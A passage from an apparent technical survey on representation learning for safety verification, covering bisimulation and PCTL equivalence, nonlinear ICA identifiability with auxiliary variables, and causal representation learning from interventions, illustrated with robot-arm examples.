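| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No mixture of A and B reproduces C, so the states s and r are not bisimilar. An even mixture gives s₁ the right probability, 0.4, but gives s₂ 0.35 instead of 0.3. But whether a PCTL formula holds depends only on the lowest and highest probability of an event over all policies, and the probability of every set of outcomes under C lies between its probabilities under A and B. The two states therefore satisfy the same PCTL formulas if s₁, s₂ and s₃ are end states.

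A richer logic, PCTL*, can distinguish such states. Song and colleagues add further transitions, after which the chance that the next two states both lie in {s₁, s₃} is 0.38 under A, 0.35 under B and 0.39 under C. The requirement that this chance be at most 0.38 is true in s and false in r. PCTL* can express this requirement, but s and r remain equivalent in PCTL. Simplifying a model by PCTL equivalence is therefore safe only for requirements written in PCTL, whereas simplifying it by bisimulation is safe for both logics.

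Definitions also differ on whether matching actions must have the same name. Mohagheghi and Salehi's definition does not require this, which suits PCTL, whose formulas range over all policies and do not refer to specific commands, but does not suit a controller with fixed commands. If a wiring fault swapped "forward" and "wait" in some states, this definition could merge those states with the normal ones, while the Givan definition would not. Panangaden (2016) reports in *Probabilistic Bisimulation* that a simple modal logic exactly characterises behavioural equivalence in probabilistic transition systems. Larsen and Skou had proved a similar theorem for discrete systems with limited branching.

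### Equal value is a weaker condition

Planning algorithms often group states by their optimal value V*(s), the expected discounted total reward from s under the best policy. Mahadevan (2026) points out in *Universal Decision Learners* that two states can have the same optimal value without being bisimilar.

Suppose one state leads with certainty to a job with reward 1. Another leads with equal probability to a job with reward 2 or a breakdown with reward 0. Both states have the same optimal value, whatever the discount, but the probability of a breakdown is 0 from the first and 1/2 from the second. A model that merges them can't support any useful bound on that probability.

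Optimal value also doesn't reflect the effects of commands that the best policy never uses. A robot at the top of a staircase may have the same optimal value as one on open floor, even though a single wrong command would make it fall. A verifier that must consider every command the controller could send has to distinguish these two states. Mahadevan notes that one can recover bisimulation by recording more information, such as the full one-step rewards and transitions or the values under every relevant policy.

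### Hidden states and readable states

In a hidden Markov model, the outputs take the place of labels. States i and j may merge only if they have the same emission probabilities, Bᵢᵧ = Bⱼᵧ for every output y, and the same probability of moving to each group. Without the emission condition, the merged state would have no definite output distribution, so we could not update beliefs about it from new outputs.

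This condition is stricter than agreement on output sequences, as the models M and N from the fair-coin example show. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares bisimulation with *trace equivalence*, under which two states match if they give the same distribution over observation sequences for every action sequence. How the two relate depends on how much of the state the observations hide, and in what way.

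In a *block MDP* the observation reveals the state. Each state may produce many different images, but no image can come from two states. Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, write this as

supp ψ(s) ∩ supp ψ(s′) = ∅ whenever s ≠ s′,

where supp ψ(s) is the set of observations that s can produce. Appearance need not serve as a label here, because the purpose of the grouping is usually to predict rewards, not images. Two states can look different in every frame and still merge. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen, for which one may group images by the position and dirtiness of the dishes and ignore the wallpaper.

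The delivery robot's task is a block MDP only if the image includes a temperature reading. Even then, an encoder that only has to match rewards may discard it.

Even when the state can be read from an image, learning to read it can be hard. Amortila and colleagues assume that the map from images to states is unknown but belongs to a known class. With a small finite state space, the number of samples needed is manageable. But for some larger systems, not knowing the map makes efficient learning impossible, even if the learner knows the state dynamics exactly in advance. They prove a similar negative result for problems that are easy only because one can group states by their optimal action values.

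### Finding the causes of reward

Partition refinement requires known transition probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues instead use *invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters and others introduced in 2016. This method looks for variables whose relation to a target stays the same across environments.

Suppose that at one site the walls are blue at the dock and white elsewhere, so colour predicts the robot's reward perfectly. At a second site, the colours are swapped. Blue now predicts no reward, but being in cell 3 predicts a reward at both sites, so only position passes the test. Data from the first site alone could not have distinguished position from colour.

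The theorem of Zhang and colleagues makes three assumptions:

- each observation determines the state;
- the components of an observation influence one another only from one time step to the next;
- each environment results from an intervention on a single component of the observation.

Let S contain every component that directly affects the reward and all of those components' direct and indirect causes. Keeping only S then gives a bisimulation-type abstraction in every environment of the family, including those absent from training. States that agree on S have the same reward. They also have the same distribution over the next values of S, because S includes all the causes of its own members.

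A representation must include the variables that affect reward only indirectly. In CartPole, a standard benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But their next values depend on the velocities of the cart and pole, so a representation without these velocities would merge states that soon behave differently.

The theorem assumes that the causal variables are components of the observation, so there is no unknown mixing function to undo. For images, Zhang and colleagues train a network on the same principle and prove bounds on its error. These bounds are similar to those in *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) for latent models that match rewards and transitions. Recovering the smallest set S also requires training environments with suitable interventions.

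Driving causes overheating, which doesn't affect reward, so S leaves it out. If the engineer made "hot" the target instead, S would contain only the motor flag, because the flag's next value depends only on its current value and the command. This matches the two-group row of the table. The method works for either target, but only if the data include that target.

### Recovering only what a task needs

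Two theorems from 2026 deal with unknown mixing functions and aim to recover only the latent variables that matter for a task. In Zheng and colleagues' setting, a latent variable influences a task through the agent's actions. They first show how conditional-independence tests can determine which tasks are active at which times, and then separate relevant from irrelevant variables within a single time step. Apart from a technical condition on patterns of zeros, this second result needs three conditions:

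- the mixing function is smooth and invertible on the observations it can produce;
- the task's sensitivities to its relevant variables vary enough from state to state to be linearly independent;
- the learned model has no more links between latent variables and tasks than the true one.

Let p be position and w wall colour on a continuous scale, and let the task depend on p². A learned model could use p + w and p − w as its variables, but it would need both to compute p. It would then have two links where the true model has one, so the limit on links rules it out. Under this limit, the learned task variables are an invertible function of only the true task variables. The theory's guarantee is weaker without the limit: the learned model uses at least as many variables for the task as the true one. Even with the limit, variables within the task block may still mix, which is the blockwise ambiguity.

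Nobody knows the true number of links in practice, so Zheng and colleagues penalise links during training. In simulations where one fifth of the variables were relevant, the learned block predicted the relevant variables well and the irrelevant ones poorly. They also edited realistic pictures of cats for tasks such as "wearing a hat". Without the penalty, the edits also changed irrelevant features such as colour. The true variables of such pictures are unknown, so this comparison relies on visual inspection. Zheng and colleagues leave the effects of limited data to future work.

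*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot's own sensors to define what is relevant. The model compresses the output of a frozen vision network with a linear map and trains one block of the result to match *proprioceptive* readings, such as joint positions and the state of the gripper. The paper defines a task-centric state as one that preserves the current readings and, for any sequence of actions, predicts future readings just as well as the full history would.

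The proof resembles the eigenvalue calculation for hidden Markov models. Both combine past, present and future observations, which here are the vision network's outputs at neighbouring times. The theorem requires the operators that replace the finite calculation's invertible matrices to be injective, so that different latent states lead to distinguishable futures. Different latent states must also give different distributions over the present output, and a smoothness condition must hold. A model that fits the joint distribution of neighbouring outputs then recovers the whole latent state up to a smooth invertible map. If training has also aligned the chosen block with the sensors closely enough, that block matches the physical variables up to an invertible matrix and a constant shift.

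This stronger guarantee covers quantities that sensors measured during training. It helps with grounding because it ties part of the latent space to known physical units, but it does not identify an unmeasured hazard. If temperature is among the readings, the aligned block must encode it. Otherwise, the theorem does not guarantee a linear relation between temperature and any learned variable.

The argument for such limited targets is that full recovery is often harder and unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues do not need interventions or a parametric form for the latent distribution. Their example is a self-driving car, which plans around other vehicles' positions and speeds, not their colours. A smaller state also makes exhaustive verification more feasible, and merging states loses nothing relevant to the safety specification if the labels include every quantity in it.

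*DSReg* (2026) objects that a representation can contain the full latent state and predict well while every learned variable mixes several physical ones. A monitor that watches a single factor, or a controller that moves a single object, may then have no variable to use. If position p and temperature h both matter to the robot's task, a blockwise guarantee allows the outputs p + h and p − h. Together they determine the temperature, but no threshold on either one alone separates safe from unsafe temperatures.

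Another objection is that the task may be a poor basis for deciding what matters. In Zheng and colleagues' setting, a motor temperature that the operators ignored counts as irrelevant, even if it can start a fire. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, warn that representations based on one reward may discard features that other tasks need. They instead train an agent without rewards to maximise *empowerment*, a measure of how many distinct outcomes it can reliably bring about. Under the paper's assumptions, the resulting representations preserve everything relevant to control and ignore the rest, which Bastankhah and colleagues present as a reward-free analogue of bisimulation.

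The method learns one representation of what can happen after a state and another of how the agent can reach it. The representation of how a state is reached can merge a position beside a locked door with the same position beside an open one, because the same actions lead to both. A verifier would need the representation of what can happen next, which keeps the two apart. The method also favors keeping motor temperature in the representation, because the robot's commands heat and cool the motor, whereas a reward for docking gives no reason to keep it. But the agent learns about such outcomes by causing them, so the delivery robot would have to overheat its motor during training.

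## Nonlinear independent component analysis and the side information it needs

If a learned model stores position and temperature only in mixed form, a monitor has no single variable to watch for overheating. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) aims to recover each latent variable separately, up to a permutation and componentwise changes. It assumes that the latent variables z₁, …, zₙ are independent and that the observed data are x = g(z). In nonlinear ICA, the mixing function g can be any smooth invertible map. The learner sees only independent samples of x and looks for an encoder h whose outputs are independent of one another.

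Finding independent outputs is easy, but they may not be the original variables. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions without restrictions on the mixing functions.

### Darmois's construction

Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the basic argument to a construction that the statistician Georges Darmois gave in 1952, which the 1999 paper generalised slightly. It turns any two continuous observations into independent variables:

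1. Replace x₁ by y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the fraction of samples whose first reading is no larger. This fraction is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ by y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the same fraction among samples that share the value x₁.

y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of x₁, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. For a third observation, y₃ is the corresponding fraction among samples that share the first two values, and so on.

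Suppose the robot arm's shoulder angle z₁ and elbow angle z₂ are independent and uniform, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One sensor measures the forearm's direction relative to the bench, x₁ = z₁ + z₂, and another measures the elbow angle, x₂ = z₂. When x₁ is at most 1, the construction gives y₁ = x₁²/2 and y₂ = x₂/x₁.

| Shoulder z₁ | Elbow z₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
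| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The outputs y₁ and y₂ have the same joint distribution as the two angles, but y₁ encodes the direction of the forearm, which depends on both joints, and y₂ encodes the elbow's share of that direction. The map has a kink at x₁ = 1 when the angles are uniform. Smooth densities that are positive everywhere would give a smooth map.

The choice of x₁ as the starting point was arbitrary. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that reordering the observations could make any of them an independent component, which is absurd. Transforming the observations first can make almost any function of them a component. Knowing the distributions of the true variables does not help, because one can stretch y₁ and y₂ to match any distributions.

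### A twist that leaves no trace

A second construction acts on the latent variables directly. It takes two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂, and rotates each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by the angle πr²/4, where r is the point's distance from the origin. Points farther from the origin therefore rotate by a larger angle.

| True state (z₁, z₂) | Angle | Learned state (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) |
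|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 45° | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (1.41, 0) | 90° | (0, 1.41) |
| (2, 0) | 180° | (−2, 0) |

The twist rotates each thin ring around the origin rigidly. The normal density is constant on each ring, so ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are still independent standard normal variables. If the learned mixing function first undoes the twist, the model produces exactly the right images, but its latent variables have an MCC of only 0.26 with the true ones and a linear R² of 0.08. The boundary of a safety limit such as z₁ < 1.9 becomes a spiral in the learned coordinates.

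The mismatch can also be confined to one region. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) describe the same twist for latent variables that are uniform on a cube. It rotates points only inside a ball, and the rotation shrinks to zero at the ball's surface. An encoder could therefore match the true state over most of its range but scramble it in one region, which might be the region that matters for safety.

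No choice of distribution for independent latent variables prevents this. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* gives a recipe that works for any smooth density with independent variables: convert each variable to a normal one using its cumulative distribution function, rotate, and convert back. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) notes more generally that applying any map that preserves the latent distribution to one solution gives another solution.

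In machine learning, the best-known statement of the problem is a 2019 theorem by Francesco Locatello and others about *disentanglement*, which means learning one variable for each factor behind the data. The theorem shows that, for two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their distribution while making every output depend on every input. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the argument as a slight variation on Darmois's. The theorem applies to methods that use only x and place no restriction on the mixing. It does not rule out that a particular training method favours the right solution. Buchholz and colleagues cite evidence that variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train an encoder and decoder together, tend to learn a restricted kind of mixing function and often recover meaningful factors. But a good fit to the data does not show that a particular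 VAE has done so.

### Why the linear case is different

If x = Az for an invertible matrix A, independence is enough to recover the latent variables up to order and scale, as long as at most one of them is normally distributed.

The proof is short for two variables. Standardising the data reduces the unknown matrix to a rotation or reflection. Suppose the learned variables differ from the true ones by a rotation through an angle α. If ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are independent, their log-density is a function of ẑ₁ plus a function of ẑ₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Written in terms of the true densities p₁ and p₂, this means that

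sin α cos α [(log p₁)″(z₁) − (log p₂)″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

Either α is a multiple of 90°, which only swaps variables or changes signs, or both second derivatives equal the same constant. Only a normal density has a logarithm whose second derivative is constant, so the right axes can be identified when the variables are not normal. The argument fails for nonlinear mixing because the angle may then change from point to point, as it does in the twist.

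### Adding an auxiliary variable

The usual fix is to observe another variable u that changes the distribution of the latent variables, such as a time segment, a class label or the task the arm is doing. The latent variables must be independent of one another given u, and the mixing function must be the same for every value of u.

A false solution then has to work for every value of u. Suppose that in a second job the shoulder's variance rises from 1 to 4 while the elbow's stays at 1. A 45° rotation still gives independent variables in the first job, but in the second the rotated variables have a covariance of 1.5.

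Khemakhem and colleagues use distributions of the form

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

The functions Tᵢⱼ are the *sufficient statistics* of zᵢ, with k for each latent variable. The density depends on u only through the coefficients λᵢⱼ(u). Qᵢ is a factor that does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. A normal variable with changing mean μ and variance σ² has k = 2, with statistics z and z² and coefficients μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

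Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- the observation is x = g(z) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of z and has a fixed distribution whose Fourier transform is nonzero almost everywhere (the case without noise is also covered);
- g is injective;
- the statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and those of each variable are linearly independent on every set of positive measure;
- there are nk + 1 values u₀, …, u_nk for which the nk × nk matrix L is invertible, where column l of L is λ(u_l) − λ(u₀).

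If two such models give the same distribution of x for every u, then

T(z) = A T̂(ẑ) + c

for an invertible matrix A and a constant vector c, where T(z) lists all the statistics of the true variables and T̂(ẑ) those of the learned ones.

With two latent variables and two statistics each, nk + 1 is five. The following five jobs are enough.

| Job | Mean and variance of z₁ | Mean and variance of z₂ | λ(u) − λ(u₀) |
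|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | (0, 1/4, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | (0, 0, 0, 1/4) |

The last four rows form a diagonal matrix with determinant 1/16, so L is invertible. Khemakhem and colleagues note that coefficients chosen independently at random satisfy the condition with probability 1. As with hidden Markov models, engineered systems can be exceptions. If a faster job always multiplies the variances of both joints by the same factor, two rows of L are proportional, so L can't be invertible however many jobs there are.

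### The proof

If two models still agree after noise is added, they also agree without it, because one can divide out the noise in the Fourier domain. So take x = g(z). The log-density of an observation is

log p(x | u) = Σᵢ [log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u) + Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)] + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g⁻¹. This last term, the Jacobian term, accounts for how the map stretches space. It causes trouble because a rival model can hide almost any distortion in it.

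The Jacobian term does not depend on u, and neither does Qᵢ. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the one for u_l therefore removes both. A rival model that fits the data has the same differences, so

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) [λᵢⱼ(u_l) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] = Σᵢⱼ T̂ᵢⱼ(ẑᵢ) [λ̂ᵢⱼ(u_l) − λ̂ᵢⱼ(u₀)] + b_l,

where b_l collects the normalising terms. There are nk such equations. In matrix form they read LᵀT(z) = L̂ᵀT̂(ẑ) + b, and multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the linear relation in the theorem. The assumption on the statistics then ensures that A is invertible.

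To reduce A to a permutation, consider the five jobs again. Job 1 implies that z₁ is a function of ẑ₁ plus a function of ẑ₂, and job 2 implies the same for z₁²:

z₁ = p(ẑ₁) + q(ẑ₂) and z₁² = r(ẑ₁) + s(ẑ₂).

Squaring the first equation produces the product 2p(ẑ₁)q(ẑ₂). The second equation allows such a product only if p or q is constant, so z₁ depends on only one learned variable. The same is true of z₂, which must depend on the other learned variable because the map is invertible. If the learned variables are normal too, p and its square are both at most quadratic, so p is linear. Only the order, scale and origin of the variables then remain undetermined.

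Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general case for k ≥ 2 by differentiating the linear relation with respect to pairs of true variables to show that no learned variable can depend on two of them. This step requires the statistics to be twice differentiable and the mixing function to have second cross-derivatives.

With a single statistic per variable, the argument works only if that statistic is not monotonic, such as z² for a normal variable whose mean stays at zero while its variance changes. The linear relation is then z₁² = aẑ₁² + bẑ₂² + c. The left side reaches its minimum along the whole curve z₁ = 0. If a and b were both nonzero, the right side would have one lowest point or none, so one of them must be zero.

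### When only the means change

The reduction fails if the latent variables are normal and u changes only their means. The only statistic is then z itself, which is monotonic. Suppose three jobs have means (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and every variance is 1. A 45° rotation moves the means to (0, 0), (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). Each cloud of points is still circular, so the rotated variables are also normal and independent in every job. Adding more jobs with different means would not reveal the right axes.

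Such data still help, because the theorem rules out every nonlinear distortion. The twist, for example, would preserve the cloud at the origin but deform the other two. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that linear ICA can remove the remaining matrix if the latent variables are also independent when all segments are pooled. If four equally common jobs have means (3, 3), (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3), the pooled variables are independent and each has two peaks, so linear ICA can separate them. Normal latent variables are an obstacle to linear ICA, although some recent theorems on world models rely on them.

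Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that a VAE with such a conditional distribution recovers the latent variables in the limit of infinite data. The proof assumes that training finds the global optimum and that the encoder can represent the exact distribution of z given x and u. They tested this *identifiable VAE*, or iVAE, on simulated data with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. It reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the variables. The data were generated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result shows only that training can succeed when those assumptions hold. A correction to the paper withdraws its claim about discrete observations, for which the mixing function can't be injective.

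### What data can check

The variation condition is the easiest of these assumptions to check. The theorem is symmetric in the two models, so we can apply it with the fitted model as the true one. If the fitted coefficients form an invertible matrix L̂ and the fitted model meets the other conditions, then every other model in the class that fits the data has statistics linearly related to those of the fitted model. With finite data, we can also measure how close L̂ is to being singular.

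Data can sometimes refute conditional independence, but never with only one segment, because Darmois's construction always finds independent variables. Two segments may not be enough either. If the mixing is linear and the latent variables are normal with mean zero, one matrix can always diagonalise both segments' covariance matrices. A third segment makes a test possible, since one matrix usually can't diagonalise three covariance matrices.

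A model can fit well even when the variables named in a safety specification are not the independent ones. If the controller chooses the direction of the forearm independently of the shoulder angle, the learner recovers the shoulder angle z₁ and the forearm direction z₁ + z₂. The theorem still applies, but no learned variable corresponds to the elbow angle z₂, so checking a limit on the elbow requires both outputs. To rule this out, an engineer needs knowledge of the mechanism or some direct measurements of the elbow.

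Hyvärinen and colleagues describe an extension that allows dependent latent variables, provided that the dependence is the same for every u. That condition also needs outside knowledge, as does the assumption that g does not change. If someone bumps the camera between jobs, the images change because of both the new viewpoint and the new distribution of poses. If g could change arbitrarily between jobs, each job would again be a problem without side information.

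Sandilya and colleagues' theorem on frozen diffusion models uses the observed input as the side information u. Interventions can also serve this purpose, with the advantage that the experimenter knows what changed.

### Learning from time

*Time-contrastive learning*, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, uses the segments of a recording as the auxiliary variable. A neural network learns to classify which segment each observation came from. With unlimited data, the best classifier's log-odds for segment τ against segment 0 equal log p(x | τ) − log p(x | 0) plus a constant. The Jacobian term cancels in this subtraction, as it does in the proof. Because the network's last layer is linear, the features below it must contain the statistics of the latent variables up to a linear map. Linear ICA can remove that map if the variables are independent overall.

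The method assumes that the segment boundaries are known, that the distributions stay constant within each segment, and that they change enough between segments. Accuracy no better than chance would show that the segments carry no information, but high accuracy doesn't show that the method has worked. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated data in which the mean of one variable changed so much between segments that the classifier could identify them from that variable alone, so it became accurate without separating the latent variables. The theory requires the classifier to learn the correct probabilities for every segment, which is much harder than learning the correct labels. The iVAE did not have this problem, because it has to model the whole distribution of x.

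Another approach uses *temporal dependence*. If the latent variables evolve independently of one another, the current value of z₁ is independent of the current and all past values of z₂. Each time lag adds a constraint that a false solution has to satisfy. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 with their own previous values. After a 45° rotation, each learned variable has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous value of the other, which shows that the solution is wrong. If both correlations were 0.9, this cross-correlation would be zero, and the rotation would be undetectable if the variables were normal.

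An early theorem, by Henning Sprekeler and others in 2014, requires the latent variables to have different autocorrelations. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many cases, and two identical pumps would not meet the requirement. Hyvärinen and Morioka's 2017 theorem requires the variables to be sufficiently dependent over time and sufficiently non-Gaussian, and it recovers each one up to a monotonic transformation. Later work covers data where nobody recorded which segment each observation belongs to, by modelling the changes in distribution with a hidden Markov model.

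An engineer can measure the autocorrelations and distributions of the learned variables to check whether they meet such conditions. The assumption that the variables evolve independently over time is harder to defend. In a real arm, accelerating the elbow pushes on the shoulder, so the joints do not evolve separately.

### Restricting the mixing function

Side information is unnecessary if g belongs to a small enough class. Buchholz and colleagues compare several.

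| Class of mixing functions | Condition at each point | Result for independent latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The derivative is the same matrix everywhere | Recovery up to order and scale if at most one variable is normal |
| Conformal, with three or more variables | The derivative is a rotation or reflection times a number | Recovery up to order, signs, shifts and a common scale, with the same exception |
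| Orthogonal coordinates | Different latent variables change x in perpendicular directions | No smooth deformation away from the boundary fits; full recovery is a conjecture |
| Volume-preserving | The map changes no volumes | Infinitely many false solutions |

A volume constraint does not rule out the twist, because the twist preserves volume. Conformal maps preserve angles, and a theorem of Joseph Liouville limits those between spaces of the same dimension (three or more) to a family with finitely many parameters. Orthogonal coordinates are much more flexible but also have exceptions. If the observations have a rotationally symmetric distribution, any rotation of them gives another solution in the class.

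Such conditions can be implausible for images. Both of the arm's joints move the forearm, so they change many of the same pixels, and the two patterns of change need not be perpendicular.

*Structural sparsity* instead limits which observations depend on which latent variables. A 2022 theorem by Yujia Zheng, Ignavier Ng and Kun Zhang requires that, for each latent variable, some set of observations has only that variable in common. Suppose three sensors depend on (z₁, z₂), (z₂, z₃) and (z₁, z₃). The first and second share only z₂, the second and third only z₃, and the first and third only z₁. The true model has six links between latent variables and sensors. If a learned model replaced z₁ and z₂ with two mixtures of them, the second and third sensors would each depend on all three latent variables, bringing the total to eight links. A learner that chooses the model with the fewest links avoids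 this mixing. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar limit to links between latent variables and tasks in their 2026 work.

The camera image of the arm violates the condition. Every pixel that responds to the shoulder also responds to the lamp, so no set of pixels has only the shoulder in common. Adding a sensor on the shoulder motor would help, because the lamp does not affect that sensor. An engineer can count the links in a fitted model, but a sparse fit doesn't prove that the true variables are the sparse ones. If the quantities in the specification were the twisted versions, the data would be the same and the learner would still return the version with six links. Wiring diagrams and knowledge of what each sensor responds to are better evidence than a sparse fit.

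### Mixture priors

A 2022 theorem by Bohdan Kivva and others needs no observed u. It assumes that the latent variables follow a mixture of normal distributions, as they would if the arm switched between jobs and nobody recorded which job it was doing. The mixing function must be injective and *piecewise affine*, meaning that it is linear plus a constant on each of several regions. Networks built from the common ReLU units compute such functions.

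The map τ between the true and learned variables is then also piecewise affine. Inside one region, it turns one mixture of normals into another by a linear map and a shift. The density of such a mixture is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The same linear map and shift must therefore relate the two mixtures over the whole space.

This leaves a matrix undetermined, as in the first auxiliary-variable theorem. If the latent variables are also independent within each component of the mixture, differences in variance between components can remove this ambiguity. For example, if the shoulder's variance quadruples from one component to another while the elbow's stays the same, only one set of axes makes both covariance matrices diagonal. A mixture may have just one normal component, but then a rotation remains undetermined.

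We can test whether a mixture with a given number of components fits the observations, but not whether the physical state has that distribution. The assumption that the mixing function is piecewise affine is also fragile, because joint angles enter an image through sines and cosines, which are not. A network can approximate these functions as closely as we like with many small pieces, but it can approximate the twist that scrambles the latent state in the same way. With finite data and no limit on the number of pieces, a scrambled model may therefore fit almost as well as the true one.

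## Using interventions to recover hidden causes

The joints of a real arm push on each other, so a method that searches for independent variables will not recover them. *Causal representation learning* lets the latent variables influence one another. The learner then has to find both the variables and the causal graph, which records what affects what. Independence no longer narrows down the solutions, so most theorems rely on interventions instead. The learner compares ordinary data with data collected after someone has changed the mechanism that determines a latent variable.

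### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* gives each latent variable an equation of the form

zᵢ = fᵢ(causes of zᵢ, εᵢ).

The noise terms εᵢ are independent of one another, and no variable is a direct or indirect cause of itself. An arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The probability of a state is a product with one factor p(zᵢ | causes of zᵢ) for each variable, and an intervention on zᵢ replaces that factor but leaves the others alone. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, distinguish three kinds:

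- a *soft* intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes;
- a *perfect* intervention removes that dependence but leaves the variable random;
- a *do-intervention* holds the variable at a fixed value.

Suppose a robot arm lifts parts of different weights. Let z₁ be the load and z₂ the sag, which is how far the forearm hangs below its commanded position. Both are in standardised units and measured from their averages:

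z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂,

where the noise terms are normal with variance 1.

Passive data determine neither the graph nor the variables. Even if an engineer could measure load and sag directly, a model in which the sag causes the load would fit equally well. When load and sag are hidden, another model can also use ε₁ and ε₂ as its state, with no arrows between them, and include the equations above in its mixing function. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "spurious ICA solution". With nonlinear mixing, even ε₁ and ε₂ are unidentifiable.

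### How an intervention changes the inverse covariance

The density of a normal state depends on the sum of its squared noise terms. For the arm this is

z₁² + (z₂ − 0.5z₁)² = 1.25z₁² − z₁z₂ + z₂².

The coefficients form the inverse covariance matrix, Θ₀ = [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]]. Suppose the engineer collects two more data sets. In one, the parts vary more in weight, so the load has variance 4. In the other, a jack under the forearm sets the sag at random with variance 1, independently of the load.

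| Data set | Squared noise terms | Inverse covariance | Change from Θ₀ | Rank of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | z₁² + (z₂ − 0.5z₁)² | [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]] | None | 0 |
| More varied loads | z₁²/4 + (z₂ − 0.5z₁)² | [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]] | [[−0.75, 0], [0, 0]] | 1 |
| Jack | z₁² + z₂² | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[−0.25, 0.5], [0.5, 0]] | 2 |

An intervention on a single variable replaces one squared term with another, so the change is the new square minus the old one and has rank at most two. The load has no causes, so both of its squares are multiples of z₁² and the change has rank one. The jack replaces (z₂ − 0.5z₁)² with z₂². These squares involve different combinations of the variables, so the change has rank two.

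Squires and colleagues study linear mixing, which preserves these ranks. Suppose two sensors report x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. The engineer can compute the inverse covariance of the readings in each data set. With more varied loads it changes by

[[−3, 1.5], [1.5, −0.75]],

which has rank one and equals −0.75 times the square of 2x₁ − x₂. This shows that the intervention hit a variable without causes and that the variable is proportional to 2x₁ − x₂, which is indeed z₁. The jack changes the matrix by [[−3, 2], [2, −1.25]], which has rank two, so its target has a cause. In the jack data the target must be independent of z₁, and the only combination of readings uncorrelated with 2x₁ − x₂ is a multiple of x₂ − x₁, which is z₂. Regressing z₂ on z₁ in the passive data then gives the strength of the arrow, up to the unknown scales.

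With more variables, the learner finds those without causes, removes their influence and repeats the procedure. The rank of Θ₀ gives the number of latent variables. Comparing interventions shows which of them share a target. Squires and colleagues prove that passive data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to identify the variables and the graph up to order and scale.

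### Weaker interventions

Suppose a spring replaces the jack and weakens the effect of load on sag from 0.5 to 0.2, which is a soft intervention. A rival model can replace the sag, z₂, with z₂ + z₁, whose dependence on the load falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and still fit all three data sets. The data still determine that the load comes before the second variable, but that variable may contain an unknown multiple of the load, so a limit on the sag is no longer a threshold on one learned coordinate.

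Squires and colleagues show that, in general, soft interventions reveal only which variables are ancestors (direct or indirect causes) of which. For example, if a load causes a beam to sag and the sag strains a cable, the learner can't tell whether the load also strains the cable directly.

The learner gets less information if the intervention changes only a variable's noise. Suppose vibration raises the variance of ε₂ to 4 but the load affects the sag as before. The inverse covariance changes by −0.75 times the square of z₂ − 0.5z₁. This change has rank one, so the intervention looks like one on a variable without causes, and the learner recovers only the part of the sag that the load does not explain. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, call this a *pure noise* intervention. They prove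 that if every intervention is of this kind, any causal graph fits the data. Shifting the mean of the noise creates the same problem if the variable has causes, but for a variable without causes, changing the mean or variance alone is a perfect intervention.

Leaving out an intervention is also harmful. With only the passive data and the more varied loads, a model with variables z₁ and z₂ − 0.5z₁ and no arrow between them fits exactly as well as the true one. Squires and colleagues prove that in the worst case each latent variable needs its own intervention.

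### Arbitrary mixing

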